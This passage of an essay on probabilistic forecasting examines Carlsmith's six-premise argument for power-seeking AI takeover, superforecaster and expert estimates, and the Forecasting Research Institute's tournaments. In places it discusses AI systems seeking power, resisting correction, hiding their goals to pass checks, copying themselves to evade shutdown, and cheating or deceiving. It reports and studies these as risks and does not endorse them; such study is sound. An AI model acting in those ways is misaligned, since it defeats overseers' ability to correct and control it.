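It is harder to object that this estimate leaves out alternative routes, because the outcome is defined as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, and that does seem to need something like cheap robots. The paper explicitly sets this bar much higher than massive progress in AI, and higher even than superhuman AGI that is expensive to run. AI could therefore transform science or warfare long before 2043 without making the estimate wrong, and the 0.4% should not be read as the chance that AI will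 change the world by then.

The outcome will also test the estimate unevenly. Suppose a rival forecaster gives transformative AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. If it does arrive, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders will look badly wrong, because that outcome was 50 times as likely under the rival's forecast as under theirs. If it doesn't, that outcome will have been only about 1.25 times as likely under their forecast as under the rival's, so even if they were right, the result will be only weak evidence in their favor.

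### Which estimates people remember

Lopsided attention to failed forecasts affects the whole debate about the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose forecasters multiply stage probabilities to give each of 100 political outsiders a 2% chance of winning, and every estimate is correct. About two will win. People will write essays about those two forecasts, and hardly anyone will look up the other 98. A collection of famous failures would therefore look much the same whether or not the method was biased.

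People cite Silver's forecast in this debate because Trump won. Yudkowsky chose Kaufman's estimate because he thought it was especially bad, and his post contains no other cases. Kaufman ended his reply by asking readers for more examples of both successes and failures. The nuclear record is less selective because it covers every commercial reactor, but it includes only a handful of accidents and one technology.

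None of these cases shows what would have happened if people had judged the question as a whole. Many people who never multiplied probabilities also dismissed Trump's chances in August 2015. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul showed that people can greatly overestimate the probability of a whole story when they don't estimate its parts separately. A fair test would give similar forecasters the same questions, have half estimate in stages and half give a single number, and record every answer before anyone knew the outcomes.

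## One six-premise argument under review: AI takeover

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, sets out one version of the AI catastrophe argument in six premises. More than thirty people have given their own probabilities for these premises. Their answers show how people handle a list of premises, though nobody can yet compare the forecasts with the outcome.

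Carlsmith's basic worry is that an AI system that makes plans will often have a reason to gain power and keep it, because power helps with almost any goal. If people build very capable systems with the wrong goals, those systems may work against attempts to correct them. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up.

He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. They are listed in the table as "powerful planners". Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them are about what happens by 2070.

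The right-hand column gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters in May 2023, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build powerful planners at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build planners that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
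| 4. Some planners in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for alternative routes, since someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to two premises could have doubled his estimate, such as raising the third from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55%. He asks readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and multiplying the highest values he found plausible gave about 40%.

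He had also tried to allow for two reasons for general doubt when he chose his probabilities. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks visions of the future like that usually turn out wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed it with worried about AI. A reader who cuts his 5% again because the story is long and specific is therefore counting some of the same doubt twice.

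### Where the superforecasters disagreed

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment first collected answers from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They worked alone at first, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. The May 2023 figures are the medians of everyone's final answers.

The group thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build these systems, want to build them and find it hard to make them safe. Their probabilities for these first three premises multiply to 42%, and his multiply to 21%. They were much more hopeful about what would happen after that. Their probability for the fifth premise is an eighth of his, and their probabilities for the fourth and sixth are less than half of his.

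Both sides answered the same six questions, so the number of premises can't by itself explain why one total is 25 times the other. Part of the gap comes from the sixth premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics rather than forecasting, since someone might accept that AI systems will take over and still think the future they create could be good. If the superforecasters had given that premise his 95% instead of their 40%, their product would have been 0.5%.

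The fifth premise matters most, and much of the debate about it is over whether a warning, such as AI systems doing a trillion dollars of damage, would lead people to act in time to prevent something worse. Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough accident could lead to bans and international agreements, and points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) disagrees in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He describes COVID-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bets that it won't even lead governments to stop risky experiments on viruses. He also thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the warning may never come.

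These are disagreements about institutions and technology. People could have them just as easily if Carlsmith had divided his argument into a different number of premises.

### Did the six-part format lower the estimates?

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole argument was 1%. The two figures needn't match, because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the six-premise format produces low numbers, which is the worry behind the multiple-stage fallacy. When the 21 forecasters answered alone in September 2022, the gap was reversed. Their medians multiplied to about 0.9%, and their median overall answer was 0.3%.

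The overall answers aren't a separate check either. In that first round, at least twelve of the 21 gave an overall figure that was the product of their six answers, after rounding. Two others gave overall figures far above the product. One gave six answers that multiply to 0.007% but put the overall chance at 5%, and the other gave answers that multiply to 0.4% but put it at 15%. These two may have been thinking of alternative routes, misread a question, or found the whole more believable than its parts.

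The forecasters surveyed were also told about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether their multiplied figures differed much from the ones they would have given directly, and in which direction. The published table of probabilities doesn't include their replies. They had already given six numbers when they were asked, so a "no" would have been weak evidence that the format hadn't influenced them.

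The superforecasters gave a much higher figure, 6%, in response to a differently worded question. They had to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and estimate the chance that humanity will go extinct, or lose most of its potential, by 2200 because people lose control of AGI. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the chance of both is about 2.4%, which is much closer to 1%. The question also allows 130 more years and doesn't require the six premises, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the format.

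We learn more from people who answered in both ways. Soares first used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then predicted that the six-premise version would give him a lower answer, and his quick guesses for it came to 69%. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six figures that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. Both men were already worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares was trying to demonstrate it.

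For the three-premise version, Carlsmith himself gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%, but he was deliberately trying to keep his answers consistent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He later thought he had set the fourth of the six premises too low and raised his estimate to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

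Nobody randomly assigned the people in this exercise to answer in six parts or in one. The six-part format may well have lowered some estimates, and Soares's drop from 77% to 69% gives a rough idea of its effect on one person. But the format can't account for most of the disagreement among Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, whose overall estimates ran from about one in five million to more than 77%.

### Does catastrophe need everything to go wrong, or survival everything to go right?

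Soares thinks Carlsmith should have listed the things that must all happen for people to survive, rather than the things that must all happen for a catastrophe. He suspects that the 5% mostly reflects a habit of giving premises middling probabilities. Three premises at 50% multiply to 12.5%, and six multiply to about 1.6%, so either catastrophe or survival will look unlikely if it is broken into a long list of requirements.

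In Soares's example of such a list, humanity makes it to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research community is competent and takes the danger seriously. Someone who assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. He argues that anyone who has estimated the chance of catastrophe from one kind of list should also try the other, and then explain why the answers differ.

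Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If there is a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 54% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40).

The same test applies to Carlsmith's list. He accepts that multiplying the probabilities of his premises gives only a lower bound on the risk, but he doubts that other routes account for as much as half of the danger from power-seeking AI. Almost any story of an AI takeover includes huge damage, the loss of human power and a catastrophic result, so premises four to six are hard to avoid. He thinks the second and third are the most likely to be false in a world where the catastrophe happens anyway, for instance if safe systems turn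 out to be easy to build and people still get it wrong. His premises are therefore more plausibly real requirements than the three items on the survival list, which Soares offered only as an illustration.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, makes a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He compares the problem to a board game, in which good players aim for positions where they can expect to win instead of just avoiding the next disaster. For AI, such a position would be one where no company or government is going to release a system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises are about whether "some" systems will cause disaster, so in theory they cover every developer. But Lifland suspects that readers picture one system and ask whether it would go wrong.

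Suppose each of 50 developers has a 2% chance of releasing a system that takes over. If their risks are independent, the chance that none does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A reader who considered only one developer would have answered 2%. But if the 2% is the chance that a safety method used by everyone has a hidden flaw, the total stays at about 2%, because the method works or fails for all 50 at once. Lifland's argument is therefore stronger for risks that differ between developers, such as carelessness, than for the basic difficulty of the technical problem. His own six probabilities multiply to 30%.

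Carlsmith replied that a full account of how things could go well would have to cover misuse of AI, other threats to humanity and much else. But he agreed that avoiding catastrophe requires reaching a state in which nobody releases such a system, and that he could have said so more clearly.

### Carlsmith's defence of breaking arguments up

Carlsmith agrees that multiplying the premises' probabilities can go wrong in the ways his critics describe. But he warns that using very few premises, or simply guessing the answer, could have hidden how much has to happen for the conclusion to be true. A bias in multiplying therefore doesn't show that either alternative is better.

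He thinks some claims do have many separate parts. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Judging this as a single event would throw away information. Dividing a claim works best where its uncertainties are separate. If one fact would make several premises true together, as Trump's skill as a campaigner might have done for Silver's stages, that fact should be its own premise.

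He also thinks the case for AI takeover can't get much shorter than three premises: the systems will arrive, making them safe will be hard, and people will fail to do it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. He believes that he and Soares differ mainly because he puts significant probability on "no" on many questions where Soares is more than 90% sure of "yes", and that these differences add up.

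This is a good reply to anyone who objects to multiplication as such, but it doesn't show whether Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities are right. After reading Soares, he said he had been thinking about raising the probability of the fifth premise, because a world that had already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage might be much closer to losing control altogether.

### Pessimists tend to be pessimistic throughout

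If the reviewers' answers reflect a few general attitudes, reviewers who rate one premise as likely should tend to rate others as likely too. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave separate probabilities for the third and fifth premises. The five who thought the third premise more likely than not gave the fifth an average probability of 76%, while the other five gave it an average of 35%. Most other pairs of premises show a similar tendency.

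Averaging people's estimates for each premise separately can make the conclusion look too unlikely, because it loses the information that the same people are optimistic or pessimistic every time. Suppose Ben doesn't know which of his advisers to trust. Half of them give each of six premises 90%, and the other half give each one 20%. The average is 55%, and six premises at 55% multiply to about 3%. But if Ben thinks one group is right about everything, and is equally likely to be either, the probability is about 27%. That is half of the first group's 53%, plus almost nothing from the second group.

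The reviewers' answers are weak evidence that this happens with AI, because there were only ten reviewers and they weren't a random sample. The twenty superforecasters who gave probabilities for both the third and fifth premises showed almost no such pattern. Those who thought the third premise more likely than not gave the fifth an average probability of 21%, and the rest gave it an average of 17%.

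A strong correlation would not show that anyone had made a mistake, either. A person who thinks governments and companies are incompetent has a good reason to give high figures to several premises. Another person might decide on a total first and then choose six numbers that produce it. Carlsmith also points out that the difficulty of making AI safe has no obvious connection with when powerful AI arrives. People's answers to the two questions may be linked only because someone with good judgement on one is likely to be right about the other.

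### The same dispute in newer work

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025) starts from an argument with only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. A reader who gave each premise a 50% chance would put the risk at 25%, compared with 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises.

But the two premises leave most of the reasons for doubt implicit. Cappelen and colleagues spell them out by describing four ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability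 of disaster is about 6%, a quarter of what the reader got from two premises.

*AI Survival Stories* begins with destruction and asks what could prevent it, which *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes as a reversal of the usual habit of starting from survival. That reversal can shift the burden of proof, but survival still needs only one of the four barriers to hold. This is demanding because of the timescale. Cappelen and colleagues, responding to a critic, say that they are considering failures over thousands of years, so a barrier that holds for a century may not be enough.

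The opposite argument is that people will have many chances to step in before AI threatens their existence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and chose it as one of three objections that are common in the media but that academics have rarely examined carefully. If there are five checkpoints and people miss the danger at each one 30% of the time, they will miss it at all five only about one time in 400, provided the misses are independent. But a system that hides its goals well enough to pass one check may pass the others for the same reason. The misses would then not be independent, and the chance of missing the danger at all five could be much higher.

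In 2026 the dispute came up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the danger in five stages:

| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't make it safe | 30% |
| Better safety methods don't either | 30% |
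| People don't shut it down after a near miss | 40% |
| It is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

These multiply to 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had made each figure conditional on the earlier ones. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He called a 2.6% risk "totally fucking insane" and wanted the world to do much more to prevent a catastrophe.

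Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that calling probabilities conditional doesn't make them good ones. He objected especially to the blogger's remark about taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each stage by general experience. Harms imagined someone who says that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and who gives survival in each year a 99% chance, which seems reasonable. That person will conclude that there is a 63% chance everyone is killed. The 63% comes from how they divided the question, since they know nothing in particular about 2093.

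Harms uses the example to criticise low estimates of danger, but the careless reasoning in it produces a very high one.

The third and fourth stages of the blogger's estimate are the most open to challenge. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than he expected, and better methods are more likely to fail too. If those methods fail 60% of the time instead of 30%, and people fail to shut the system down 60% of the time instead of 40%, the total rises from 2.6% to 7.8%. Harms also names dangers that the stages don't cover, such as people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, or people gradually losing influence to machines that outcompete them. The blogger had given misuse a separate probability of 8%, so his estimate for AI disasters of all kinds was well above 2.6%.

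### Which premises have gained evidence

By December 2026, Carlsmith's first premise has gained the most support. The best AI systems outperform most specialists at some tasks in mathematics, programming and computer security, and they can carry out long plans. His estimate of 65% by 2070 now looks too low, though some people may still doubt whether any one system fully has all three properties he describes. His second premise has gained nearly as much support, because companies compete to build and sell systems that act on plans of their own.

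The evidence is mixed on the third premise, that safe AI systems are *much* harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. AI systems sometimes cheat or deceive, and developers can't reliably prevent it. But most of the time these systems do roughly what people want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats "AI develops the wrong goals" and "AI seeks power to achieve them" as separate claims. A program that cheats on a test is some evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

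Bentham's Bulldog took today's friendly chatbots as a sign that ordinary training works, but Harms thinks they look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do serious damage. If he is right, their good behaviour now is weak evidence of how more capable systems would behave.

The last three premises remain untested. No AI system has done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, so nobody has seen how the world would respond if one did. Small incidents are evidence both for and against a takeover, because they show that systems can misbehave but also give people a chance to learn how to stop them. The sixth premise is mainly a question of values, which experiments can't settle.

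### How to recompute

If Ben treats the first two premises as certain and leaves the other figures alone, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate rises from 5% to about 10%, and the superforecasters' product rises from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Five years of rapid progress in AI therefore make little difference to a listener who agreed with the superforecasters, because most of their doubt was about the later premises. If that listener raised the probability of the fifth premise from 5% to 20%, the product would quadruple.

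Ben shouldn't raise the later figures merely because the first two premises have come true, since those figures are already conditional on both being true. But he should reconsider them if the premises came true in a way he hadn't expected. Carlsmith's 65% allowed for powerful systems arriving as late as the 2060s, with little time left for a disaster before 2070. If they arrive in the 2020s, there are four more decades for something to go wrong, and people have had less time to prepare. Soares told Carlsmith that he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070. On the other hand, Ben may decide that studying weaker systems first makes the later ones easier to control.

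Suppose that after thinking about all this, Ben gives the last four premises 60%, 45%, 25% and 80%. They multiply to 5.4%. If he thinks there is a 2% chance of an AI takeover when the premises aren't all true, his total is about 7%.

He can then do what Soares recommends and estimate the probability of the opposite outcome. He lists what would have to happen for people to keep control until 2070, then adds the ways they might keep it even if part of the list fails. Suppose he gets 70%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but his add up to 77%. He has either missed some routes to one of the outcomes or set some probabilities too low, and he should find out which before he relies on the 7%.

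## Forecasters and specialists who argued about AI extinction

The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's six questions argued mostly with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice had superforecasters argue at length with specialists who were more worried about AI. Neither side persuaded the other much either time, and the Institute has tried to work out why.

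### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI or other dangers such as pandemics. They worked through four stages and competed in teams for cash prizes. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

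These were the median estimates for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, so some of the gap over AI may reflect a general difference in outlook. But the gap was widest for AI, even though the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

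In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that the two sides failed to converge because many participants had hardly met the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. If he was right, the superforecasters were doubtful partly because the arguments were unfamiliar. Some participants had similar complaints. One recalled that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Another had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain why it wasn't mostly hype.

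Anchoring may have affected the numbers too. The question documents mentioned estimates of around 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and from Carlsmith, and one participant suspected that the worried participants hadn't wanted to seem more extreme than that. But this would have lowered the experts' figures and made the gap between the groups look smaller than it was.

### Eight weeks on one subject

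In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time, and covered only AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an *adversarial collaboration* in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning a project in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

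The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them questioned outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might settle their disagreement.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI held all the power and a billion people survived would not have counted. A commenter on the Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, objected to this focus because he thought extremely bad outcomes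 were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. However, three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One said they now had a better idea of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them.

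Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things in the longer term.
4. They differed about more basic matters that have nothing to do with AI in particular.

The project gives moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. But people can summarise an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

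The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how far apart superforecasters and specialists are in general. This choice probably also made agreement less likely, since the sceptics had already spent months in a tournament about these risks and kept their estimates below 1%. But the organisers wanted to learn why people disagree, and a small group with strong, well-explained views is useful for that.

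Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't usually end in full agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could respond to the results of studies they had run together, while people arguing about 2100 had to rely mostly on each other's reasons.

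### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main one. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These are some of their median answers to the second part:

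| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills many people in one event and more in another | 17% | 1.3% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| Most people who have thought carefully accept a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 2% | 0.1% |
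| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 28% | 1% |

None of these events would bring the two medians within a factor of ten of each other. The figures are also unstable. The concerned participants' median for the second event was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it, but 17% when they spent an hour. The disaster would thus make the median participant more worried according to the first estimate, and less worried according to the second.

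The most promising crux was whether testers would find, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues call a typical pair of participants Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gives the catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and Yael gives it 22.9%. If testers find these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If testers don't find them, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both think this second result is more likely, so on average the answer should narrow their gap by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

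A small expected change in credence isn't a sign of stubbornness. If Blake's credences are consistent, his credence today must equal the average of the credences he might have later, weighted by how likely he is to end up with each. So someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later being at 1% or above. Still, different expectations about the next few years seem to explain little of the disagreement, at least when we take them one at a time. Nobody asked the participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

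For both groups, the most informative question answerable by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would be much less worried if leading safety researchers became much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about those researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all. One of the seven, Gus, said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

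This may be partly because a safety researcher might lose standing among colleagues by calling the danger tiny, and a superforecaster by calling it large, so each might wait for others to move first. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw their peers as a source of information. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. The published report doesn't name the participants, which should have made changing one's mind a little easier, but the project provides no way to separate the two motives.

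### The next thousand years

The sceptics still thought AI could be harmful. Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe drop in well-being.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
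| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns needn't add up to 100%. Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

The agreement comes partly from the longer period and partly from the wider set of outcomes. For the period before 2100, the sceptics thought the wider set about 60 times as likely as existential catastrophe, while the concerned group thought it less than twice as likely. Widening the set reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to about 5, but increased the gap between them from 20 to 27 percentage points.

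Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use powerful AI widely. Many of them still considered the danger serious. As Gus put it, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

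### Three explanations of the disagreement

Different evidence is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because the two groups spent weeks sharing what they knew and their estimates barely changed. Even when they imagined learning the same new fact, their estimates stayed far apart. A specialist may know things about AI that are hard to pass on in a forum post or a video call, so the project can't have removed every difference in evidence. But the unshared evidence would have to be very strong to explain so large a gap.

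They might instead have started with different assumptions about how often dramatic change occurs. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the idea that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans spread. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which would be more extraordinary, AI wiping out humanity or humanity surviving alongside something much smarter.

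Their forecasts of economic growth fit this explanation. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than any sceptic did.

As in the debate over the time of perils, people with such different starting points can learn the same thing and still disagree. If both groups saw evidence that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't, the sceptics' final median should rise from 0.12% to only about 1.2%, but the concerned group's should rise from 20% to about 71%.

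The remaining explanation is that the groups trusted long arguments to different degrees. Several sceptics gave this reason, and three said their biggest disagreement with the other side was over the long chain of events that extinction would require. Claire wrote that there were "Many steps to get from (A) now to (Z) extinction", many of them improbable. Flint said that each step would have to turn out about as badly as possible.

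Claire and Flint doubted that a series of events would happen, much as Ben doubted that Ana's builder would meet every deadline. Other sceptics distrusted the reasoning itself. Gus thought people should be very wary of thought experiments, and Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". This attitude fits the answers about a theoretical solution to AI safety, which would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' unchanged. However, the concerned group would choose the experts who decided whether the solution worked, so the sceptics may have distrusted those experts as much as the theory.

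The concerned participants also relied on a long list of requirements, arguing that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. One of them, Teshi, described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success" and the concerned side's as "default-failure". In Yael's summary, extinction looks conjunctive to the sceptics, meaning that many things must all happen for it to occur, while non-extinction looks conjunctive to the concerned side. Both sides therefore doubted long lists of requirements, but they applied that doubt to different outcomes. Which outcome people think needs a long list depends largely on what they expect to happen by default.

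The data therefore suggest that the disagreement comes more from different starting assumptions than from different evidence. Different levels of trust in theory probably matter too, but they overlap with those assumptions, so we can't tell how much they add. The sceptics' own accounts don't settle this, because someone who finds a conclusion absurd may sincerely object that the argument has too many steps, even if a shorter argument would have persuaded them no more. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing whether the same people also distrust long arguments on other subjects, but they haven't run such a study.

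### How their near-term forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
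|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI was improving in general, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each result alone is less than four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'.

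On climate technology, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. So the scores don't support a general habit of expecting either fast or slow change.

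Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI looked at a different survey. Its median forecasts were about right on two tests of AI ability, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which covered computer security.

The Institute has since set up a panel that answers the same questions about AI repeatedly, and the panel's superforecasters have moved closer to its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups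 gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

These forecasts are too new to show who was right, but one has had an early test. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI has kept improving quickly since then, so both medians now look too low.

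Asking the same people repeatedly helps distinguish a real change of mind from a change in who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this a partial remedy for the problems of expert surveys, which include selection, anchoring and question wording. The panel's members converged on AI's likely impact, but that doesn't show that they agree about extinction.

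### From test scores to extinction

The experts did better at predicting AI's test scores, but the tournament gives little support for trusting their estimates of extinction more because of it. The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

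The two kinds of question also test different beliefs. A maths score is some evidence of how capable AI is becoming. The sceptics' low estimates rested mostly on other claims, such as that AI probably won't want to harm people, that people will respond to warnings, and that killing everyone is hard. They already thought powerful AI had about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so becoming certain of it would barely raise their estimates if they changed nothing else. The same was true of the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith.

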